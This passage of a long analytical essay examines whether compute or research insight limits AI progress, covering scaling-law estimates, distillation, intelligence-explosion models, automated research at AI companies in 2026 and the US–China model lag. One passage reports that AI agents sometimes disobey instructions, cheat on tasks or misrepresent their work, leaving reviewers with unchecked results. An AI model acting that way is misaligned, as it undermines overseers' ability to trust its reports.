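N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other two terms are the errors from too small a model and too little text. The paper then treats each parameter and each word as worth more every year, and finds the rate of increase that best fits hundreds of past models. This assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which they don't. Epoch AI reports a critic's argument that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

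*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* applies the direct method to models released between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average over several capability levels gives the 60-fold estimate, while the median gives 16. The author expects about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

The figures differ partly because they count different things. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, while the newer one also covers the reinforcement learning that follows. The newer figure also measures how quickly followers match what a leader has already done, and followers can train on the leader's outputs or aim at the same tests. Estimates also depend on the level of capability chosen as the target. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress*, an easy target makes better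 methods look unimportant, because old methods could reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, old methods might need almost unlimited compute, so nearly all the progress is attributed to better methods.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by rerunning old methods themselves. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs 3.7-fold. The combined improvement was only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han think their small runs, of at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, miss gains that appear at larger scales, and they did not test text written by other models.

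| Source | Improvement per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | Public methods and text, rerun at small scale |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80% range 2 to 50) | A best guess for all training |
| *Catch-up algorithmic progress* | 16- to 60-fold | Matching existing capabilities, 2023–2025 |

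### Ideas that only pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the threefold figure, which adds up to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even with published estimates for the improvements they couldn't test, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

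Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by making the models bigger. Epoch AI reads their results as showing that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to the transformer increased efficiency 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training text multiplied it by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the researchers could reconstruct, which is about 2.1-fold a year.

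The paper's main weakness is that it extrapolates from LSTM experiments below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to runs about 100,000 times as large. It also leaves out reinforcement learning. But if it is even roughly right, much of the progress that seemed to come from many new ideas came from one 2017 idea, the transformer, which became more valuable as companies bought more chips.

This makes it harder to treat ideas and compute as rival explanations. On the two figures above, 16 times the compute roughly triples the value of the transformer. The earlier calculation of China's lag assumed that both sides gain equally from a new method, so it may understate how much chips matter. A poorer laboratory might also overlook a good idea because it looks unimpressive in a small experiment. However, Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and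 thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### Comparison with a human lifetime

Human learning is the best available evidence that AI research is missing a principle. If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, it performs roughly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 30 years (about 9.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds), which is enough to produce a working scientist. The largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 500 times as much. If a model trained with that much compute still can't do everything the scientist can, the brain may be using a much better way of learning.

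The comparison depends heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain does. Carlsmith's plausible range runs from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP a second, which makes the training run equal to 50,000 lifetimes at the low end and five at the high end. A model also learns far more subjects than any person. Five hundred lifetimes might be a reasonable amount of computation for the knowledge of 500 specialists, particularly since the developer can then run as many copies as it likes.

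The gap in data between people and AI models is harder to explain away. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour has taken in about 200 million by adulthood. Developers train their best models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as much.

Evolution may have done some of the learning in advance. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers disguised objects such as ladders and monsters in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise them. Players finished the original in under two minutes but needed more than 20 for the disguised version. They had relied on prior knowledge, though the experiment can't show how much of it came from evolution and how much from childhood. The human genome has about three billion base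 pairs, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while a leading model's parameters fill terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to encode a finished model, but it could encode a good starting structure and drives such as curiosity.

People also learn from what they see and hear. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that a child's sensory experience may match or exceed a model's training data in quantity. Patel estimates it at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. A better argument than either estimate is Patel's point that people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else, so most of that sensory data can't be what makes people good at learning.

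A third reply is that brains are bigger than the models, with perhaps 100 trillion synapses, and that larger models need less data. Under the error formula, when a developer divides compute sensibly between model size and text, the error from limited size and the error from limited text are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the error from limited size, so the error from limited text could nearly double without raising the total. In the best-known fit, the error from limited text is inversely proportional to the 0.28th power of the amount of text, so the model could manage with about an eighth as much. Size therefore leaves most of a 50,000-fold gap unexplained, at least if the formula still holds so far from the models used to fit it.

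A machine can also make up for limited experience by computing more. The program EfficientZero V2 beat the human baseline on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play, by learning how each game worked and planning inside its own simulation. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that most ways of learning from less data will need more compute than developers use now.

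In a reply, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the central problem remains. Nobody has a general learning program that could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If anyone had one, he says, the self-driving car companies would have used it. The essay says a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could probably (60%) learn to drive from about two years of varied experience, but agrees that a few ideas are still missing. The disagreement is mostly about how strange those ideas will be.

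### LeCun and Sutskever

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 to build something else. He thinks machines need a "world model", a system that predicts what would happen next given the present state of the world and an imagined action. A machine with a good world model could test a plan before acting on it. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April that almost no AI agents can do this. He called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

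LeCun was less absolute in June, when he allowed that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). A civilisation with four centuries would have time for the slow way. By late November he was saying that training on written text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). This may be true, but companies already train models on images and video as well.

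Much of his evidence concerns the physical world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports his complaint that nobody has a household robot or a car that can drive itself everywhere. As with Dettmers's doubts about robots, this evidence matters less if AGI only has to do intellectual work, though a system that couldn't handle objects might be a poor experimental scientist. LeCun also has a financial interest in the answer, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build world models.

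Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, makes an argument that applies more directly to intellectual work. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Patel in November 2025, he said that the field spent 2012 to 2020 on research and the next five years scaling up a recipe that worked. He thinks compute is now so plentiful that another hundredfold increase would help but wouldn't transform everything.

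He thinks the fundamental problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he says models are like the first, only more so. Developers may make the problem worse by designing training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to pass.

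In reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a single score, so it learns very little from each attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that on the longest tasks a model may gain less than one bit of information for every 10,000 tokens it writes. A teenager learning to drive, by contrast, can tell at once that a turn is going badly. Sutskever thinks a similar internal sense of progress would make training more efficient, but doesn't think it is the whole answer. He says he has opinions about the deeper principle but can't discuss them, so people outside his company can't check whether he has found anything.

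He takes human learning as proof that a better method exists, but admits the argument is weaker if neurons do more computing than people suppose. He also says finding a new method needs much less compute than building the best product. AlexNet, which began the current wave of neural networks in 2012, ran on two GPUs, and the original transformer paper used no more than 64 in any experiment. Patel objected that the transformer took over only after people had seen it work at larger and larger scales. The results from Gundlach and colleagues support Patel on this point.

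### The results of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests something Sutskever and LeCun both think current models do badly. The player gets an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup it uses to compare models on equal terms.

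A rise that large in six months is strong evidence against the view that systems built by today's developers can't learn new rules from a little experience. It is weaker evidence about what was holding them back. OpenAI trained Astra on a very large cluster but may also have used new methods, and we can't tell from a test score how much each contributed. If new methods were responsible, Sutskever was right that the field needed research, and the research went quickly. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools for managing what it keeps in view, a gain of 37 points without further training.

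The result doesn't show how efficiently Astra acquired its skills. Developers had six months to build similar games for practice, and Sutskever could say that a student who has practised enough games will do well at a new one. Games with fixed rules and quick feedback are also much easier than research, where it can take years to find out that an idea is wrong. Even a perfect score would give LeCun little evidence about robots, and the foundation itself does not claim that Astra is AGI.

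Researchers still find major ideas. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that reasoning models such as o1 were as large an improvement as the transformer, at least on some tests. The two came about seven years apart. At that rate, humanity in the novel could expect more than 50 further advances of this size before the fleet arrived, although two examples are a poor basis for a rate.

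AI that falls short of AGI might also help find the missing ideas. Patel says the laboratories plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the need for data would slow automated AI research but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating. If so, even a missing principle might only delay AGI.

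### How ideas reach a rival

Two countries can use the same idea at the same time, which they can't do with a chip. Google published the transformer in 2017, and anyone could use it. Publication helps the leader as well as the follower, because American developers still read the academic literature and can borrow from Chinese papers. Companies have become more secretive since 2017, as Sutskever's silence shows.

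Researchers carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Some move from rich laboratories to poorer ones, but others move the other way, and Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Ideas can also be stolen. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A thief who copied a model's parameters would have its abilities at once, but not necessarily the knowledge needed to build the next one. Stolen research notes would provide more of that knowledge, but not a working model.

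Distillation transfers some abilities without a break-in. A follower does roughly this:

1. It opens accounts with the leader's service, sometimes through intermediaries, and sends a large number of questions and tasks.
2. It saves the answers, along with any reasoning the service displays.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the mathematics.
4. It trains its own model to produce the remaining answers word by word.
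5. It continues with its own reinforcement learning, so that the model also learns from trial and error.

Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch AI says about four billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But smaller copies are less capable. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The follower also needs its own equipment for the last step, and by the time it has finished, the leader may have a better model.

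Developers can interfere with the first two steps by checking who their customers are, blocking accounts whose questions look like an attempt to collect training data, and showing only a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic says its early measures of this kind have worked well so far. Developers can also reserve their strongest models for selected customers, though this loses them sales. None of these measures helps against someone who only needs to know that a method works.

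The short gap between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 shows how valuable that knowledge can be. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model's reasoning, and that the model improved with more training and more time to think. It hid the full reasoning, so nobody could simply copy it. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model two months later, and published its method with the finished R1 in January 2025. If the training took a few months, DeepSeek can't have spent long searching for the right approach.

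But DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement-learning technique it used for R1 in February 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1, so it might have developed R1 without o1's example. Epoch AI gives a second example: a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Both teams were already competent in their fields. Knowing that something can be done saves such teams from pursuing approaches that fail, but it wouldn't help a team without the skill or the chips to try.

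In the novel, humanity can't keep a working idea from the Trisolarans because the sophons can read any program. American companies can hide their methods better, but selling a model reveals what it can do.

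## How to tell whether compute or insight is the bottleneck

AI companies find new methods by having researchers run experiments on computers, so a company that isn't finding enough could be short of researchers or compute. To find out which, using the definition of a bottleneck given at the start, we would give the company 10% more researchers, then 10% more compute instead, and see which speeds up its research more. As far as outsiders know, no company has tried this, so economists have had to use indirect evidence such as payrolls and chip prices.

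The number of researchers is an imperfect proxy for insight. More researchers usually produce more ideas, but a company could hire thousands and still miss the kind of principle Sutskever thinks the field lacks. Records of steady progress can't show whether such a principle exists.

### Substitutes and complements

A production function is a formula for how much a producer gets out of given amounts of its inputs. The bakery formula was one, but economists usually let each input partly replace the other. With two equally important inputs, a common version is:

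research output = (½ × compute<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × labour<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Labour is the work of researchers, whether human or artificial. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. A company that minimises its costs will use 2% more compute per researcher if σ is 2, but only 0.5% more if σ is 0.5. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, output is the square root of the product of compute and labour. When σ is 0, neither input can replace the other, as in the bakery.

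Now suppose a company keeps the same chips and multiplies its research labour by ten, or has an unlimited amount of it:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| Near 0 | No change | No change |

The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the 0.83 figure and puts the ceiling on the speed-up at about 30 times. So even if the inputs are complements and compute is certain to limit progress eventually, there could still be a large speed-up first.

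Chan and colleagues suggest that a large AI workforce could greatly speed up research, because progress would slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many researchers today. But the effect of losing researchers is weak evidence of the effect of adding them. At an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth reduces output by 82%, while multiplying it by ten raises output by only 82%.

The elasticity also determines how badly a shortage of chips hurts a country, and whether the country should respond by adding compute or researchers. Suppose a developer has as many researchers as its rival but a sixteenth of the compute, which is roughly the compute ratio the Institute for Progress estimates for Chinese companies. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling its compute would raise its output by 89%, while doubling its researchers would raise it by 3%, so the shortage could be crippling. At an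 elasticity of 2, doubling compute would raise output by 17% and doubling researchers would raise it by 77%, so the developer could work around the shortage fairly easily by adding researchers.

### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They compiled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of employees, their pay, the price of compute and the amount used for research.

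Their method relies on companies responding to prices. Computing has become much cheaper compared with researchers, so a company that can easily replace one with the other should have moved heavily towards computing. If companies choose the cheapest way to get a given amount of research done, then:

log(compute per researcher) = σ × log(pay ÷ price of compute) + constant

In the baseline version, σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per researcher.

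The second version counts experiments instead of FLOP. Researchers may need to test an idea on a model nearly as large as the best ones, and the best ones keep growing. If the largest training run becomes 100 times bigger, a test at a tenth of its size also needs 100 times as much compute. Whitfill and Wu divide research compute by the compute used for training to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run.

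This reverses the result. Although each operation became cheaper, frontier models grew so fast that the price of an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

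Both results depend on a poorly supported estimate of research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts the same estimate of training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit they report is less impressive than it looks.

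The ratio could be badly wrong even for 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, though the two estimates may define experiments differently. An error in the ratio would affect the estimated elasticity only if the ratio was wrong by different factors in different years of the decade.

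The other data have problems too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu reran the analysis in several ways, such as using only DeepMind, where the pay data are best, or leaving out 2024, when AI might already have been helping with research. The second version's estimate stayed near or below zero in all of these checks. The baseline estimate mostly stayed well above 1, but fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, although a value below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes.

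They don't say which version is right. The baseline uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. The data cover only four companies, whose pay, chips and training runs all grew over the same years, so it is hard to separate the effect of prices from the effect of scale.

Evidence about experiments gives some support to the second version. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. The transformer's small advantage in small experiments fits this. However, Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have already used very small models to predict how large ones will perform, and might learn to do it better. But predicting how one design will improve with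 size is easier than knowing whether an unfamiliar design will overtake it.

More efficient methods could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that past improvements did this, and that experiments and training runs could keep getting faster on the same hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, such improvements make no difference, because they also give the company a more capable frontier model to test its ideas against. A company could refuse to scale up and use the saved compute for more tests, but the models it studied would then fall behind the frontier.

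### Research that speeds itself up

If AI did the research, better AI would mean more research, which would produce better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly good ideas run out. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth model, which also works for AI software, the growth rate is proportional to (research effort)<sup>λ</sup> ÷ (software level)<sup>β</sup>. A larger λ means that extra effort helps more, and a larger β means that ideas run out faster.

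Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to the software level, so the growth rate is proportional to the level raised to the power λ − β. It rises if λ is larger than β. Economists usually write this as a condition on r, the returns to research effort:

r = λ ÷ β, and progress accelerates if r > 1

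At r = 1.2, doubling the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2.3. That more than doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling of effort takes less time. At r = 0.8, the same doubling multiplies efficiency by only 1.7, and progress slows. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures for technology as a whole, 0.75 and 2.4, give an r of about 0.3, so AI research would have to be unusually productive for the loop to sustain itself.

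Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI research. Their central figures run from 1.2 to 1.9, so r may be above 1. Using the averages behind these figures, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculated that after full automation each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, provided r stayed the same and nothing else slowed it.

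The uncertainty is large. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The data also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from added compute, which would make the estimates of r too high. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting papers' authors, which could push r in either direction. Estimates of this kind also mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining, which could make r too low.

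The condition also assumes that research needs only labour. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this assumption is safe if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r has to be multiplied by labour's share of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Using a third as labour's share reduces r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, which is too low for progress to accelerate. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually limits research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that progress would have accelerated even with a fixed human staff, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible.

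Most of the argument for an explosion in AI research therefore depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured well. The studies are also not fully independent, since Whitfill co-wrote this one, the estimates of r and Cunningham's paper.

### Efficiency and capability

Another problem is that using r means treating many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that, if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His October paper therefore divides research into tasks and separates progress in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks.

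In his model, neither kind of progress helps for long without the other. If AI becomes cheaper to run but can't take on new tasks, researchers wait for the people who do the remaining tasks. If it takes on new tasks but doesn't become cheaper, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. The loop accelerates only if both have returns above 1.

For efficiency, the calculation is simple. Tadepalli estimates that the work AI can do per unit of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of researchers at leading companies about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale:

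efficiency returns = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

He estimates capability from the length of task that AI can finish half the time, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Under his assumptions about how research divides into long and short tasks, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. When he counts only the progress that comes from software, the capability returns are 3.45, far above the threshold.

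The return on efficiency could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52, and the return on capability from 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the ranges for all his inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency has the lower return, which was true in 80% of the draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

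That suggests the likely bottleneck is ideas for doing the same work with fewer operations. But the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, so we can't use it to tell whether ideas or experiments are scarcer. If experiments are as necessary as Whitfill and Wu's second version implies, an explosion could fail even when both returns are above 1.

### Automated research in 2026

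AI companies began to hand over a substantial part of their research to AI in 2026, which partly tests whether compute or insight is the bottleneck. Anthropic divided its work on developing models into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by the staff time each took. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's account, the share AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. AI also wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code by May. In July OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have been below 1% at the start of the year.

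In September, Chan and his co-authors still described AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady, and judged that the gains from automation had not reached the level needed for an explosion. If cheap research labour were all that mattered, the pace should have jumped.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate what that level is. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capabilities with Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, and multiply three quantities:

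return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

One estimate puts the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Past models gained about 6.5 index points each time efficiency rose by a factor of 2.7. So each additional point has to increase research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

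For a real-world comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's productivity benefit was close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

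The fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think so themselves, a 2025 trial found that AI made experienced programmers slower, and engineering is only part of research. But 9% is an average, and the latest few points may have been worth more than the early ones.

The threshold itself is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency for all training grows tenfold a year. If so, and if research inputs still triple, the return to research becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

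#### Why the pace has not jumped

Incomplete automation could explain most of the missing speed-up without any shortage of compute or ideas. Suppose AI did its 26% of Anthropic's work without taking any staff time, and the staff put all their time into the other 74%. The company would do 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times, as much work. Automating half the work would double output, and automating 90% would multiply it by ten. If this is the explanation, the speed-up should stay modest for some time and then grow quickly as the automated share rises. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

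People also have to check what the agents produce. Chan and his co-authors note that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. A company that ran ten times as many agents without hiring more reviewers might only get a longer queue of unchecked results. This bottleneck would ease if the agents became more trustworthy or better at judging each other's work. Anthropic's tests show some sign of such improvement. Its Mythos model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for the previous year's models.

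If compute were the bottleneck, a company's agents would have plenty of reasonable ideas and no chips on which to try them. OpenAI gave agents a much larger share of its research compute, which is weak evidence against an extreme shortage of compute for experiments. If experiments were the only thing holding it back, it would have had little reason to use chips for more labour. But the agents' share started below 1%, so the increase may have taken little compute from experiments.

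The simplest explanation is delay. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so improvements that agents made in August might not appear in a product until the end of the year or later. If delay is the whole explanation, the pace should pick up in 2027 even if companies don't automate any further.

Fifth, agents may have been finding the easy improvements first. Suppose a training run spends half its computing on each of two processes, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing that process needs, the whole run would only become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of progress that stall until someone improves the other process. They also think AI may become excellent at improvements it can easily measure while remaining poor at finding, for example, a new way to learn from little experience. The loop could then run fast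 for a while and still leave the missing principle undiscovered.

Outsiders can't yet tell these explanations apart. The most useful figures would be how long agents wait for chips and how long their results wait for reviewers, but companies don't publish either.

### Budgets, allocations and surveys

A company's budget offers a simpler test. If managers spend sensibly, the last dollar they spend on chips and the last dollar on people should produce the same amount of research. An input's share of the budget then equals the percentage by which research would grow if the company had 1% more of that input. If salaries are a third of the budget and computing is most of the rest, 10% more researchers would increase research by about 3%, and 10% more compute would increase it by up to 7%. Compute would be the bottleneck under the definition used here, because the same percentage increase in compute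 would add about twice as much research.

Budgets reflect only what managers believe, though, and managers could be wrong. The test also fails for companies that can't buy as much as they want at the market price. Export controls may keep a Chinese company's spending on chips low just when one more chip would help it most. And because budget shares reflect the effects of small changes, they can't show what would happen if AI multiplied research labour by ten.

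How companies divide their compute is weak evidence about whether compute or insight is the bottleneck. A developer that puts 90% into experiments must think there are valuable ideas to find, which suggests that insight is scarce. But it also needs that compute to find them, so the same figure could support the view that compute is scarce. "Experiments" covers everything that didn't go directly into a released model, including failed large runs and models the company decided not to sell. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers.

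One proposed test is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The survey would be easy to run, and managers know things that don't appear in budgets. But few managers could answer precisely enough to distinguish between different elasticities of substitution between researchers and compute. In a constant-elasticity formula that weights the two equally, doubling only the researchers raises output by 46% at an elasticity of 2, by 41% at 1 and by 33% at 0.5.

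Asking how progress would have gone with half the researchers doesn't help much, because different elasticities give similar answers (output falls to 73%, 71% or 67% of its actual level). Only an elasticity close to zero gives a clearly different answer, 50%. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the possibilities much better, but no manager has experience of that.

The best evidence would come from experiments in which a company randomly gave some teams extra compute and others extra researchers. Cunningham and colleagues say this would be expensive, and suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents. Even then, teams share ideas, which could blur the comparison, and a trial of a few months would miss discoveries that take years. The company would also have to use large enough models, because small experiments can't distinguish between Whitfill and Wu's two versions.

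### When chips supply the labour

Automation changes how countries compare. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company's research labour is its human staff plus however many AI researchers its chips can run. While people do most of the work, a company can partly make up for a shortage of chips by hiring. With a sixteenth of its rival's compute and the same number of people, it produces 12% as much research as its rival if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 0.5, and 39% as much at an elasticity of 2.

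Once AI does nearly all the research, the same company has a sixteenth of the labour as well as a sixteenth of the compute for experiments, so its output is about 6% of its rival's, whatever the elasticity. China's large supply of trained researchers would then help it much less, and the American advantage in chips would matter more than it does today. More efficient software could offset this by letting the same chips run more AI researchers and more experiments, but only until American companies had the same software.

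Humanity in the novel can misjudge the elasticity without serious harm. If compute and labour turned out to be strict complements, it would only have to expand its chip factories as fast as its research staff. An r below 1 would also harm it less than it would harm a company hoping for an explosion by 2028, because a civilisation that keeps adding people and chips for centuries doesn't need its research to accelerate by itself.

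## How far behind a known rival is

Mowshowitz's fourth claim was that the rival is within reach. Humanity in the novel can't test a Trisolaran computer, but anyone can pay to use the leading American AI models, and most of the leading Chinese ones are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Researchers can therefore give both countries' models the same tests and estimate how many months separate them. Estimates for 2026 range from under two months to almost a year.

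### From test scores to months

Most of the estimates that follow use Epoch AI's index of combined test scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To calculate it, Epoch AI assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each test, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known results. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that a test's difficulty is the ability at which a model would score 50%. In symbols:

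expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−slope × (ability − difficulty)</sup>)

The slope is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. The formula puts every model on the same scale, so two models can be compared even if they didn't take exactly the same tests.

To measure China's lag, Epoch AI does the following for each day:

1. It finds the highest score that any Chinese model had reached by then.
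2. It looks back for the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal.
3. It counts the time between the two dates.

The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 151.6. The best American score was about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model clearly better than Kimi K2.6, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it was released. The lag would grow by a day each day until a better Chinese model came out.

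The estimated lag depends on how one treats the gap between model releases. The top American score jumped from 150 with GPT-5 in August to 153.5 with Gemini 3 Pro in November. If it had risen in a straight line between those releases, it would have passed 151.6 in late September, and the lag would be nearly seven months.

### The estimates so far

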